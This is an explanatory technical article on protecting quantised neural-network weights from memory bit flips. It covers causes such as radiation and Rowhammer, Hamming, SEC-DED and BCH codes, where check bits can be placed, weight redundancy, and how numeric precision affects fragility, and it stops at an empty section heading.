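# Error correction in quantised neural networks: why there is little room for check bits, and how compression can be combined with resistance to bit flips

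## What does a flipped bit do to a stored weight, and how can a code repair it?

Error correction for quantised neural networks is the part of fault-tolerant computing that deals with errors in a compressed network's stored weights. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, through many multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and training sets their values. ResNet-18, a small image classifier, has 11.7 million weights, and large language models have billions. To save memory and energy, engineers round the weights to integers of eight bits or fewer, which is called quantisation. These integers are stored in computer memory, which is very reliable, but occasionally a stored 0 is read back as a 1, or a 1 as a 0. Error-correcting codes repair these bit flips using extra bits, but a quantised weight has few bits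 to spare.

Weights are more exposed to bit flips than a network's other data because they stay in memory longer. Intermediate results last a few milliseconds, whereas weights collect flips for as long as they remain loaded. Guan, Ning and colleagues (2019) therefore protect only the weights in *In-Place Zero-Space Memory Protection for CNN*. They consider bit error rates (the share of stored bits that have flipped before any correction) as high as one in a thousand. A flipped weight also affects every later inference, or run of the finished network on a new input. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) contrasts this with a flip in a language model's temporary working memory, which affects only the requests that share the damaged block.

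### Where the flips come from

Radiation is the classic cause of bit flips. A single energetic particle that crosses a chip leaves a dense track of electric charge, which can immediately change a stored bit. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) put one of Google's AI chips in a proton beam to learn whether it could work in orbit. From the errors they saw, they estimated that the radiation dose expected in orbit would cause on the order of one wrong result per three million inferences, with no error reported.

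Engineers may lower a memory's supply voltage to save energy, accepting that its cells will hold their bits less reliably. In *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories with Permutation Invariance Enabled Selective (PIES) Protection*, Gao, Yin and colleagues (2026) cite measurements on SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor. Lowering the voltage until the bit error rate reached 1 per cent reduced switching power by about 72 per cent and power at rest by 47 per cent.

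Transistors age over years as the voltage across them raises the threshold at which they switch, which shrinks the memory cell's margin against electrical noise. The wear is worst in a cell that holds the same value most of the time. Hanif and Shafique (2021) point out in *DNN-Life* that a network reloads the same weights for every input, so an imbalance in the stored bits persists.

Finally, Rowhammer is an attack in which a program accesses one row of DRAM, the main memory of most machines, so rapidly that charge drains from neighbouring rows and bits there flip. This lets someone who is only allowed to run programs on a shared machine alter another user's data. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) gave the first demonstration on a discrete GPU, the kind of processor on which most neural networks run. The attack produced eight flips on an NVIDIA A6000 with its error correction switched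 off. A single flip reduced the accuracy of each of five image classifiers to below 1 per cent. In the example the researchers highlight, accuracy fell from 80 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

That figure does not carry over to quantised networks. The weights in the GPUHammer tests were 16-bit floating-point numbers, which store an exponent as well as digits. The flip hit the exponent's top bit, which multiplies a typical weight smaller than 1 by 65,536. Quantised weights are stored as integers, which have no exponent and cannot leave their range, and this limits the damage from a single flip. The limit depends on how the integer was made and how it is stored.

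### From a real number to eight stored bits

The usual method is symmetric linear quantisation. "Linear" means that the permitted values lie at equal distances, and "symmetric" that they lie around zero without an offset. For weights $w$ stored in $b$ bits each, Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, write it as

$$s=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{b-1}-1},\qquad q=\mathrm{clip}\big(\mathrm{round}(w/s),\,-2^{b-1},\,2^{b-1}-1\big)$$

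Here $s$ is the scale factor, $q$ is the integer stored in memory, and "clip" moves any result outside the permitted range to the nearest limit. The network recovers an approximate weight as $s \times q$.

Suppose the largest weight in a layer has magnitude 0.635 and each weight is stored in eight bits (INT8). The scale factor, or step, is 0.635 / 127 = 0.005. A weight of 0.0243 divided by 0.005 gives 4.86, which rounds to 5, so the network uses 5 × 0.005 = 0.025. Rounding changes each weight by at most half a step, 0.0025. With four bits (INT4), the divisor is 7 instead of 127, the step grows to about 0.091, and the same weight rounds to zero.

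*DeepNcode* (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024) uses one scale factor for each layer, while SANAI uses one for each output channel. Both have far fewer scale factors than weights, and the scale factors are ordinary floating-point numbers. A flipped bit in a scale factor would enlarge or shrink every weight in that layer or channel. Not all experiments include this risk. Gao and colleagues, for instance, inject errors only into the weight matrices.

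Engineers can quantise a network after training or during it. In post-training quantisation, they compute the scale factors and round the weights of a finished network, with no further training. This is quick, but the accuracy lost to rounding is not recovered. In quantisation-aware training, the network is trained with rounded weights so that it can adapt to them. In the loop Guan and colleagues describe, the network computes its output with the quantised weights, and the training algorithm uses the error to work out how each weight should change. It applies those changes to a full-precision copy of the weights, then rounds the copy to get the next quantised set. The copy is necessary because most single changes are much smaller than one quantisation step and would be lost in the rounding. This method requires the training data and enough computing time for a training run. Protection methods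 differ in the same way, since some work on a finished network and others need to train it again.

The integers go into memory in two's complement, the standard way to store signed numbers. If the bits are $v_0$ (lowest) to $v_{b-1}$ (highest), their value is

$$q=-2^{b-1}v_{b-1}+\sum_{i=0}^{b-2}2^{i}v_i$$

Every bit counts for a power of two, and the highest counts negatively, so that it acts as the sign bit. In INT8 the sign bit is worth −128 and the other seven together at most 127. The integer 5 is 00000101, or 4 + 1. One flip can have very different effects on it, here converted back to weights with the scale factor of 0.005:

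| Flipped bit | Stored pattern | Integer | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 00000101 | 5 | 0.025 |
| bit 0 (lowest) | 00000100 | 4 | 0.020 |
| bit 6 | 01000101 | 69 | 0.345 |
| bit 7 (sign) | 10000101 | −123 | −0.615 |

A flip in bit $j$ changes the integer by exactly $2^j$. In the lowest bit that is one step, about as bad as careless rounding. In the sign bit it is 128 steps, half the range, which turns one of the smallest weights in the layer into nearly the largest, with the opposite sign. For example, −1 is stored as 11111111, and clearing its sign bit gives 127. This 128-step change is the ceiling mentioned above, and it is why many protection schemes concentrate on the high-order bits and leave the low-order ones unprotected.

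### From a parity bit to codes that repair several flips

The simplest protection is a parity bit, chosen so that the total number of ones is even. The pattern 00000101 has two ones, so its parity bit is 0. If any one of the nine bits flips, the count becomes odd and the memory controller detects an error. Parity doesn't show which bit flipped, so the controller can't correct it, but it can still limit the harm. In one of the baselines that Guan and colleagues test, a weight that fails its parity check becomes zero, which is a decent guess because most weights are small. Two flips in the same weight leave the count even, so the check misses them.

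Finding the flipped bit requires several overlapping parity checks. Richard Hamming published the standard construction in 1950. For four data bits it uses three check bits, making a seven-bit codeword. The positions are numbered 1 to 7, with the check bits at 1, 2 and 4. Every position number is a sum of one or more of these three numbers (5 is 4 + 1, for example), and the checks in that sum cover the bit at that position. Check 1 therefore covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, check 2 covers 2, 3, 6 and 7, and check 4 covers 4, 5, 6 and 7.

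Take the INT4 weight 5, whose bits are 0101, and write them into positions 3, 5, 6 and 7.

- Check 1 finds 0, 1 and 1 at positions 3, 5 and 7. The count of ones is already even, so the bit at position 1 is 0.
- Check 2 finds 0, 0 and 1 at positions 3, 6 and 7. The count is odd, so the bit at position 2 is 1.
- Check 4 finds 1, 0 and 1 at positions 5, 6 and 7, and the bit at position 4 is 0.

The codeword is 0100101. Now let the weight's sign bit flip, the one at position 3:

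| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | check | check | data (sign) | check | data | data | data |
| Written | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Read back | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Without the check bits, the weight would now be 1101, which is −3. Velčický and colleagues use this change from 5 to −3 to show how much an attacker can achieve with one flip. With the check bits, the decoder counts the 1s again. Check 1 covers 0, 1, 1, 1 and fails. Check 2 covers 1, 1, 0, 1 and fails. Check 4 covers 0, 1, 0, 1 and passes. The numbers of the failed checks add up to 1 + 2 = 3, so the decoder flips position 3 back and the weight is 5 again. A flip in a check bit is just as easy to repair, because only that check fails. The three checks have eight possible outcomes, one for each of the seven positions and one for no flip.

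That leaves no outcome to indicate two flips. If positions 3 and 5 both change, checks 2 and 4 fail, their numbers add up to 6, and the decoder flips the bit at position 6, which was correct. The weight now reads 1011, or −5, and the codeword has three wrong bits instead of two.

A SEC-DED code (single-error correction, double-error detection) addresses this problem by adding one parity bit over the whole codeword. In the example, the seven bits contain three ones, so the eighth bit is 1, making the total even. After one flip, the number of ones is odd, and the decoder corrects the error as before. After two flips, the number is even again, but some of the smaller checks fail. A single flip cannot produce this combination, so the decoder reports an error and leaves the bits unchanged. Three flips make the number odd, and the decoder may treat them as a single flip and make a wrong correction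 without warning.

Attacks on GPU memory can now cause three flips in one codeword. *GPUHammer* had reported only isolated flips, so it could recommend the card's built-in SEC-DED code as a remedy. A year later, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026) reported 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA GPU models with error correction off. It counted 387 double flips and 2 triple flips within 16-byte blocks, the size it assumes the GPU's code covers. On an A6000 with error correction on, the attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one stopped the GPU until a reset. The code also miscorrected some triple flips, so wrong data went on into the computation.

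Random flips overwhelm a SEC-DED code too once they are frequent enough. The version common in computer memory adds eight check bits to 64 data bits. If flips occur independently, then at a bit error rate of 0.1 per cent about one in 400 of these 72-bit codewords contains two or more flips. At 1 per cent, a rate that designers of low-voltage memory consider, about one in six does.

BCH codes, named after Bose, Ray-Chaudhuri and Hocquenghem, extend the Hamming code to correct several flips. In a Hamming code, the failed checks give one equation with one unknown, the position of the flip. A BCH code that corrects up to $t$ flips gives $t$ equations, in an arithmetic on blocks of $m$ bits, and the decoder solves them together to find the positions. Each equation needs at most $m$ check bits, and the codeword can be up to $2^m-1$ bits long. The seven-bit Hamming code is the case with $m=3$ and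 $t=1$. Rahaman and colleagues use 127-bit codewords, so $m$ is 7. Correcting 4 flips takes 28 check bits, and at a bit error rate of 1 per cent such a codeword fails about once in a hundred. Correcting 12 flips takes 77 check bits and leaves only 50 for data.

### Beside the weights or inside them

These codes don't determine where the check bits go. Usually they are stored beside the weights, in memory set apart for them. Every weight keeps all its bits, so the network's clean accuracy (its accuracy when no bit has flipped) does not change, but the check bits take up extra memory. On the A6000, error correction takes 6.25 per cent of the memory capacity and, according to Lin and colleagues, can slow a network by up to 10 per cent. Stronger schemes need more memory. For example, Velčický and colleagues replace two's complement with longer bit patterns that differ from each other in many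 bits, which needs at least 50 per cent more memory than the original network.

Alternatively, check bits can overwrite some of the weights' own bits. These embedded check bits do not enlarge the model file, but they reduce the precision of the weights. If the lowest bit of every INT8 weight holds a check bit, seven bits are left for the value, and the step in the example above doubles from 0.005 to 0.01. In INT4, the same substitution leaves 8 levels out of 16. Eight-bit weights often contain a bit that can be inferred from the others, and overwriting that bit instead reduces the loss of precision or avoids it entirely.

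## How many bits does protection need, and how many can a quantised weight spare?

The seven-bit codeword worked through above needs three check bits because every position must have its own outcome, with one left over for no flip. In general, $k$ data bits and $r$ check bits make $k+r+1$ cases, and $r$ checks have $2^r$ outcomes. The number of check bits therefore has to satisfy

$$2^r \ge k+r+1$$

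This is the Hamming condition. The seven-bit codeword meets it exactly, since 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. A SEC-DED code needs one more check bit.

| Data bits | What they hold | SEC-DED check bits | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | one INT4 weight | 4 | 100% |
| 8 | one INT8 weight | 5 | 62.5% |
| 16 | two INT8 weights | 6 | 37.5% |
| 32 | four INT8 weights | 7 | 21.9% |
| 64 | eight INT8 or sixteen INT4 weights | 8 | 12.5% |

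Doubling the data requires only one more check bit, because each extra check doubles the number of possible outcomes. Short words therefore need more check bits relative to their length. An INT4 weight with its own codeword takes up eight bits, as much memory as an unprotected INT8 weight. If sixteen INT4 weights share a codeword, the overhead falls to half a check bit per weight.

### Fitting seven check bits into 64

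In the table, the check bits have their own memory. If the model file must not grow, they have to fit inside the block itself. Guan and colleagues do this with a SEC-DED code that has 57 data bits and 7 check bits in each 64-bit codeword, written (64,57). No SEC-DED code fits more data into 64 bits. Six of the check bits have $2^6 = 64$ outcomes, exactly enough for an error in any one of the 57 + 6 bits plus the case of no error, and the seventh is the overall parity bit.

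The precision lost to those seven bits depends on the number format. The following figures are calculations that assume the check bits overwrite the lowest bits of the weights.

| Format | Weights in 64 bits | Average bits left per weight | Largest change to a weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit float | 2 | 28.5 | 0.0002% of its own value |
| BF16 | 4 | 14.25 | 2.3% of its own value |
| INT8 | 8 | 7.125 | one step, 0.8% of the largest weight |
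| INT4 | 16 | 3.56 | one step, 14% of the largest weight |

A 32-bit float has 23 fraction bits, the binary digits after the leading 1. Two such floats have 46, and if neither loses more than its lowest four, no weight changes by as much as $2^{-19}$ of its value. BF16 is a 16-bit float with 8 exponent bits and only 7 fraction bits, so losing two of them already hurts a little. In the integer formats, seven weights in every block lose their lowest bit and the rest keep all their bits. A block holds eight weights in INT8 and sixteen in INT4.

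The percentages understate the damage to integers. A float's error is proportional to the weight, whereas an integer's error is the same for large and small weights, and most weights are small. In all nine image classifiers that Guan and colleagues examined, at least 95 per cent of the INT8 weights have a magnitude below 32, a quarter of the range. On an INT4 scale with the same limits, a quarter of the range is less than two steps, so an error of one step would be more than half the size of almost every weight.

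### High-order bits that carry no information

The same measurements suggest that check bits would fit better just below the sign bit, where small weights carry redundant bits. In two's complement, any INT8 value from −64 to 63 has the same bit in position 6 as in the sign position. From −32 to 31, positions 6 and 5 both repeat the sign. A decoder can restore these bits by copying the sign bit, so check bits can replace them without loss of precision. In ResNet-18, 99.66 per cent of the weights have a magnitude below 32 and only 0.02 per cent reach 64. In SqueezeNet, a much smaller classifier meant for mobile devices, the figures are 95.16 and 0.22 per cent. Roughly 2,000 ResNet-18 weights still need bit 6, so Guan and colleagues retrain the network before storing check bits there.

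These bits are spare because many weights share a single scale factor. Guan and colleagues divide all the weights in a layer by the largest one. One unusually large weight therefore sets the step size for the whole layer, and the other weights end up close to zero, with their top bits unused. Engineers who want more accuracy from the same eight bits narrow the range so that the weights use those top bits too.

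One way to do it is to give each output channel its own scale factor, as Rahaman and colleagues do. In the earlier example, the layer's scale factor gives a step of 0.005. If the largest weight in one channel is 0.075, that channel's integers run from −15 to 15 and fit into five bits, leaving three spare. With its own scale factor, the channel has a step of about 0.0006 and its integers run from −127 to 127. The largest weight in every channel then needs all eight bits.

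Engineers can also set the clipping limit below the largest weight. If the example layer had ResNet-18's distribution, a limit of 0.16 would clip 0.34 per cent of the weights. The step for the rest would be four times finer, so the two idle bits would now store extra precision.

At INT4, a tight range is almost necessary. With one scale factor for a whole layer, most weights in a network like ResNet-18 would round to 0, 1 or −1. Four-bit formats for language models therefore commonly use a separate scale factor for each group of 32 to 128 weights.

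Room for check bits can therefore come from low-order bits or from idle high-order bits, and quantisation reduces both. Using fewer bits per weight makes each low-order bit more valuable, and better-fitted ranges leave fewer high-order bits idle. If an INT8 weight has an idle high-order bit, a tighter quantiser would have used that bit for precision or left it out of the file.

### How much redundancy do stored weights contain?

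Information theory provides a measure of this room that does not depend on where in the weight it lies. If a stored value $x$ occurs with frequency $p(x)$, the entropy of the weights is

$$H=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

The entropy of quantised weights is the smallest average number of bits per weight that a lossless compressor could achieve if it treated each weight separately. Redundancy is the number of bits stored per weight minus the entropy.

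Sixteen-bit floats have plenty of bits to spare. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025), which presents a compressed format called DFloat11, measured BF16 weights in recent language models. The sign and fraction bits are almost incompressible, but the eight exponent bits carry only about 2.6 bits of information, and only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occur. Each 16-bit weight therefore carries about 10.6 bits of information. A simple model gives nearly the same figure. According to *LCT* (2026), numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution and rounded to BF16 have an entropy of 10.464 bits. The paper also found exponent entropies of 2.58 to 2.70 bits in the six largest groups of weights in Nemotron-H-8B, a language model.

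Eight-bit floats, which have four or five exponent bits, keep some of this redundancy. *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (2025) found that their exponents still compress well. *Embedding Compression via Spherical Coordinates* (2026) cites a method called ECF8 that shrinks such weights by up to 26.9 per cent, or about 2.2 bits out of 8.

Guan and colleagues measured the share of INT8 weights in each magnitude range, which sets an upper limit on the entropy. In ResNet-18, 99.66 per cent of weights have magnitudes below 32. If these were spread evenly over the 63 integers from −31 to 31, and the rest evenly over their own ranges, the entropy would be 6.0 bits per weight. Real weights peak at zero, which can only lower it. At least two of the eight bits per weight are therefore redundant. That makes at least 16 redundant bits in a block of eight weights, while the (64,57) code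 needs seven check bits.

That result depends on having one scale factor for each layer. To see what tighter ranges do, assume that the weights follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. *UniCASE* (2026) describes the weights of ResNet-18 and two other small classifiers as roughly of this shape. With a step of $s$, the entropy is about $\log_2(\sigma/s)+2.05$. The scale factor ties the step to the largest weight. If that weight is $c$ standard deviations from zero and each weight has $b$ bits, then

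$$b-H\approx \log_2 c-1.05$$

with a small correction (0.01 bits for INT8 and 0.19 for INT4) because the largest integer is 127 or 7 instead of 128 or 8. Apart from that correction, $b$ has dropped out. Going from eight bits to four removes information and storage in equal measure, and the redundancy depends almost entirely on how far the largest weight stands out from the others.

In a channel of 576 weights (3 × 3 filters over 64 inputs), the largest weight is typically about 3.3 standard deviations from zero, so each INT8 weight has 0.7 redundant bits. In a group of 32 weights, the largest is about 2.4 standard deviations from zero, so each INT4 weight has 0.4 redundant bits.

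| Weights | Stored bits | Entropy | Redundant bits in a 64-bit block | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, language models | 16 | about 10.6 | about 22 | measured |
| 8-bit float | 8 | about 5.8 in the best case | up to 17 | best compression achieved |
| INT8, ResNet-18, one scale factor per layer | 8 | at most 6.0 | at least 16 | limit from measured shares |
| INT8, one scale factor per 576 weights | 8 | about 7.3 | between 5 and 6 | bell-curve estimate |
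| INT4, one scale factor per 32 weights | 4 | about 3.6 | about 6 | bell-curve estimate |

Both estimates fall just short of the seven bits that a SEC-DED code needs. They are probably somewhat too low, because trained weights tend to have more outliers than a bell curve. The work on ECF8, for example, describes weights with heavy-tailed distributions. With INT4 groups of 128 weights instead of 32, the estimate rises to about 10 bits a block. INT4 weights therefore have some redundancy, but very little once the ranges are tight.

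The spare capacity is also scattered. Entropy is an average over many weights, while a decoder has to know exactly which stored bits are check bits. In ResNet-18 with one scale factor per layer, about one weight in 5,000 needs its top magnitude bit. In the bell-curve examples it is one in ten for INT8 and nearly one in four for INT4, so hardly any block has the same bits free as its neighbours. Lossless compressors can gather this scattered redundancy by giving common values short bit patterns and rare values long ones. But the compressed weights need more protection than before, because one flipped bit can shift the boundary between two weights, and the decoder may then misread everything that follows until it finds a boundary again.

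### Longer blocks need fewer check bits and fail more often

The 64-bit block is a convention that suits memory hardware, and a longer one would need fewer check bits for each weight. The drawback is that a SEC-DED code repairs one flip per codeword however long the codeword is. If each of $n$ bits flips independently with probability $p$, then among $N$ codewords the expected number with two or more flips is

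$$N\left[1-(1-p)^n-np(1-p)^{n-1}\right]\approx \tfrac{1}{2}Nn^2p^2$$

where the approximation holds as long as $np$ is small. ResNet-18's 11.7 million weights take up 93.6 million bits in INT8. With check bits stored beside the weights, the formula gives:

| Data bits per codeword | Check bits per INT8 weight | Extra memory | Uncorrectable codewords at bit error rate 0.0001 | At 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
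| 8 | 5 | 62.5% | 9 | 910 |
| 32 | 1.75 | 21.9% | 22 | 2,100 |
| 64 | 1 | 12.5% | 37 | 3,600 |
| 128 | 0.56 | 7.0% | 68 | 6,200 |
| 256 | 0.31 | 3.9% | 127 | 10,800 |

Protecting 256 data bits at a time instead of 64 cuts the memory overhead by about two thirds but roughly triples the number of failures. In *Uncovering the Limits of ECCs in Vision Transformers*, Ahmadilivani, Roots and colleagues (2026) found the same trade-off when they injected bit flips into two small vision transformers, which are image classifiers built like language models. They compared SEC-DED codes over 64-bit and 128-bit memory lines. The shorter lines preserved accuracy better but needed 12.5 per cent extra memory instead of 7.

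If the check bits sit inside the weights, the codeword has 64 bits instead of 72, which helps slightly. ResNet-18 then consists of about 1.46 million blocks. At a bit error rate of 0.0001, about 9,400 bits flip. The code repairs more than 99 per cent of these flips and leaves an expected 29 blocks uncorrectable. At 0.001, about 94,000 bits flip. The code repairs about 94 per cent of them and leaves about 2,800 blocks uncorrectable. The number of failed blocks rises almost a hundredfold when the error rate rises tenfold, because a block fails only if at least two of its bits flip.

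In *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs*, Raji, Zaree and Soroush (2025) correct single flips and set the weight to zero if more than one bit flips. They report that this takes 47.5 per cent more chip area. With one codeword per weight, a double flip means zeroing only one weight. If a codeword covers a 64-bit block, the decoder can detect a double flip but cannot locate it, so the system has to zero the whole block (eight INT8 weights or sixteen INT4 weights) or leave the two wrong bits in place.

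Codes that correct several flips change the picture. Rahaman and colleagues show that for independent flips the decisive quantity is $t/n$, the share of a codeword's bits that the code can correct. As long as the bit error rate $p$ is below $t/n$, the probability that a codeword fails is at most

$$\exp\left(-2n\left(\tfrac{t}{n}-p\right)^2\right)$$

This limit shrinks as the codeword grows, because the proportion of bits that flip varies less in a long codeword. A 255-bit BCH code that corrects 8 flips has almost the same $t/n$ as the earlier 127-bit code that corrects 4, but at a bit error rate of 1 per cent it fails on about one codeword in 800 instead of one in a hundred. Its 64 check bits take up 25 per cent of the codeword, compared with 22 per cent for the shorter code. A longer block is therefore worthwhile if the number of flips the code corrects grows with it, though the decoder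 becomes more complicated. Memory makers have some room for stronger codes. According to *RangeGuard* (2026), the stacked memory on AI processors usually comes with 16 check bits for every 256 data bits, and a SEC-DED code of that length would need only 10.

All of these numbers assume that flips are independent. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) calls this a first approximation that suits isolated upsets or memory that spreads neighbouring bits across different codewords. But a particle often flips several adjacent cells. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026) draws on published radiation data and has 33 per cent of simulated strikes flip two or more adjacent bits. With its distribution of run lengths, about 3,500 strikes would produce the example's 9,400 flips. If neighbouring bits shared a codeword, more than 1,000 blocks would be uncorrectable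 instead of 29. The table is therefore optimistic for radiation unless the hardware interleaves its codewords.

### What floating-point weights allow without retraining

BF16 networks have some 22 redundant bits in every 64, so they can hold much stronger codes than quantised networks can. A group at the Universitat Politècnica de València has worked out how much stronger these codes can be. *On Improving the Robustness Of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ruiz-García, 2024) describes a version in which every 16-bit parameter gets its own codeword and the network needs no retraining.

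The researchers first look for low-order bits that don't matter. They overwrite the lowest bit of every parameter and measure accuracy, then repeat the test with the lowest two bits, and so on until accuracy falls by more than one percentage point. To make the test severe, they flip the highest of these bits and set the others equal to it, which keeps the new value from landing close to the original by chance. Within the one-point limit, they could overwrite six bits per parameter in LeNet-5, a tiny network that reads handwritten digits, and three in GoogLeNet, which has 6.6 million parameters and sorts images into a thousand categories. Overwriting a fourth bit lowered GoogLeNet's accuracy by 4.8 points.

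The high-order exponent bits can also be spared, because they vary little between parameters. BF16 stores the exponent with 127 added to it, and for the magnitudes that occur in a network, the stored value always began with 011. The next bit was 1 in more than 99.9 per cent of parameters. The bit after that was 1 in only about 80 per cent of GoogLeNet's parameters, but forcing both bits to 1 everywhere lowered accuracy by only 0.15 points. Forcing one more bit reduced GoogLeNet's accuracy to 0.1 per cent. Together, the five fixed exponent bits and the spare fraction bits provide 11 usable bits out of 16 in LeNet-5 and 8 out of 16 in GoogLeNet.

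With eight check bits for eight data bits, a code can correct any one or two flips, as well as runs of three or four adjacent flips. This code lowered GoogLeNet's clean accuracy from 69.77 to 69.13 per cent and LeNet-5's by 0.02 points. With six check bits, a code can still correct one flip or two adjacent flips, and GoogLeNet lost 0.1 points in the best arrangement. The codes need no extra memory, but on a reconfigurable chip running LeNet-5, adding the decoders increased the number of logic cells used by 7 to 20 per cent, depending on the code.

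A method with lower overhead protects just one bit of each weight. When Ahmadilivani and colleagues flipped each bit position of a 16-bit vision transformer in turn, the top exponent bit, which the GPUHammer attack also hit, caused nearly all the harm. Their scheme, MSET, copies that bit over the two lowest fraction bits and takes a majority vote among the three before each inference. Without protection, accuracy dropped sharply at a bit error rate of 0.00000001, or a handful of flips in the whole network. A conventional SEC-DED code kept accuracy high up to 0.00001. MSET alone kept the networks working at 0.00003, and the two together at 0.0001. MSET outperformed the SEC-DED code because flips in most other positions barely matter, and because a second flip elsewhere in the memory line does not affect its vote.

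*Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters* (2025) uses one bit per parameter, the lowest, as a parity bit. It inverts that bit where necessary to make the number of ones even, and sets a parameter to zero if it later fails the parity check. On average, about half of the parameters need the inversion, which has a negligible effect on a 32-bit float.

These methods lose much of their advantage at INT8. The parity scheme would move half of the weights by a full step. MSET's two copies would take two of the eight bits, making the step four times as coarse, and would protect only the sign bit. A flip in the next bit down would still move a weight by 64 steps. No single bit in an integer accounts for nearly all the damage, unlike the top exponent bit in a float. Ruiz-García similarly concludes that the Valencia method has negligible overhead for 32-bit and BF16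 networks but loses most of its benefits at INT8.

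## Does lower precision make a network more or less fragile?

Floating-point weights have room for check bits partly because of their exponents, which are also where a bit flip does the most damage. Researchers disagree about whether replacing a network's floats with small integers makes it less fragile. *From Arithmetic to Logic* concludes that lower precision consistently helps. Ribes, Malek and colleagues, in *Reliability Analysis of Compressed CNNs*, conclude that quantisation can significantly lower fault tolerance.

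The results disagree partly because some experiments flip a single bit and record the damage, while others flip a fixed share of all stored bits, so a smaller model receives fewer flips. The outcome also depends on how closely the range of the number format fits the weights.

### Wide exponents

A flip in bit $j$ of a float's exponent multiplies or divides the weight by $2^{2^j}$. Each extra exponent bit therefore squares the largest possible factor. For weights smaller than 1, the top exponent bit is normally 0, so flipping it makes the weight larger:

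| Format | Exponent bits | Factor for the top exponent bit | A weight of 0.02 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| E4M11 | 4 | 256 | 5.1 |
| FP16 | 5 | 65,536 | 1,311 |
| BF16 and 32-bit float | 8 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 6.8 × 10³⁶ |

E4M11 is a custom 16-bit format with one sign bit, four exponent bits and eleven fraction bits. *Fault Robustness of Custom Floating-Point and Integer Formats* (Haripriya and Tudu, presented at the ICML conference in 2026) compares it with thirteen other formats, using simulated random multi-bit memory faults in three image classifiers (MobileNetV2, EfficientNet-B0 and ResNet-18) on three sets of small images. In the worst case, exponent faults lowered E4M11's accuracy by 6.1 per cent on average, compared with 34.6 per cent for FP16 and 36.2 per cent for BF16. Without faults, E4M11's accuracy was 0.23 per cent below that of 32-bit floats.

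FP16 and BF16 lost almost the same amount, although the largest factor is far greater in BF16. Presumably a weight of 1,311 is already so much larger than its neighbours that increasing it further changes little.

Integers have no exponent, but Haripriya and Tudu prefer E4M11 because it rounds more accurately. They measure this with the signal-to-quantisation-noise ratio, which compares the power of the original values with that of the rounding errors. E4M11 reaches about 79.5 decibels, INT16 about 10.7 decibels less and INT8 about 58.8 less. The typical rounding error is therefore 0.01 per cent of a typical value in E4M11 and 9 per cent in INT8. That is high even for INT8, whose error would be about 0.75 per cent with one scale factor for each channel of 576 normally distributed weights. The comparison supports narrow exponents in 16-bit floats, but a better-fitted INT8 quantiser would lose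 less precision than theirs and take half the memory of E4M11.

*From Arithmetic to Logic* shows that networks using floats can fail abruptly. Networks using either 32-bit or 16-bit floats dropped to random guessing at bit error rates around 0.00001. The researchers flipped each bit independently and ran about 100 trials at each error rate. Their basic test network had one hidden layer of 256 neurons, and the experiments used handwritten digits, clothing images, spoken keywords and machine sounds.

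The expected number of bit flips explains this threshold. For digit images of 784 pixels, the network has about 203,000 weights, so a rate of 0.00001 flips about 65 of its 6.5 million bits, including, on average, two top exponent bits. The same calculation fits the paper's finding that wider networks fail sooner. At that rate, an average of 0.5 top exponent bits flip in a network with 64 hidden neurons, which stayed robust, compared with eight in a network with 1,024, which lost nearly 40 per cent accuracy. The paper attributes the effect of width to errors that add up within each neuron, but the larger number of exposed bits may explain much of it.

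### The range matters more than the number of bits

For integer weights, the same paper derives the expected squared error in a neuron's output. When flips are rare and the scale factor stays intact, its formula reduces to

$$E\big[(\Delta y)^2\big]\approx p\,\frac{4^b-1}{3}\,s^2\sum_i x_i^2$$

Here $p$ is the bit error rate, $b$ the number of bits per weight, $s$ the scale factor and $x_i$ the neuron's inputs. The fraction is the sum of the squared bit values, $1+4+16+\dots$, because a flip in bit $j$ changes the integer by $2^j$.

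If the step size $s$ is fixed, removing one bit makes the expected squared error about four times smaller, because of the factor $4^b$. But a format with fewer bits needs larger steps to cover the same range, and the two effects almost cancel. If the largest weight is $M$, symmetric quantisation sets $s=M/(2^{b-1}-1)$, and the expected squared error per weight is $1.35\,pM^2$ for INT8 and $1.73\,pM^2$ for INT4. At a given bit error rate, an integer network's exposure therefore depends mainly on $M$.

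*Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling* (2024) shows how damaging bit flips can be when a format's range is too wide for the weights. It stores ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, in an 8-bit fixed-point format with one sign bit, two integer bits and five fraction bits, which always covers −4 to almost 4. A sign flip changes a weight by 4, compared with 0.64 in the earlier example, where the scale factor was fitted to a largest weight of 0.635, so the squared error is nearly 40 times larger. The paper proposes multiplying the weights by a constant before storage and dividing by it after reading, which shrinks the errors by the same factor. At a bit error rate of 0.0001, this raised accuracy by 54.4 percentage points. The unscaled network must therefore have lost most of its accuracy, even though its weights had no exponent bits.

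An overly wide range can also make the unquantised network in a comparison look worse. In *Self-Supervised Pretraining and Quantization for Fault Tolerant Neural Networks*, Milazzo, Fosson and colleagues (2025) found that quantised ResNet-50 stayed near its fault-free accuracy up to a fault rate of 0.0001, while unprotected full-precision networks failed at low rates. But for the full-precision networks, they injected the faults into a 32-bit fixed-point format with 15 integer bits, where one flip can change a weight by 16,384. The result is therefore stronger evidence for using a tight range than for choosing integers over floats. Quantisation also reduced fault-free accuracy on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images with ten classes, where the quantised network with ordinary pretraining reached only 25.5 per cent.

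### What one random flip does

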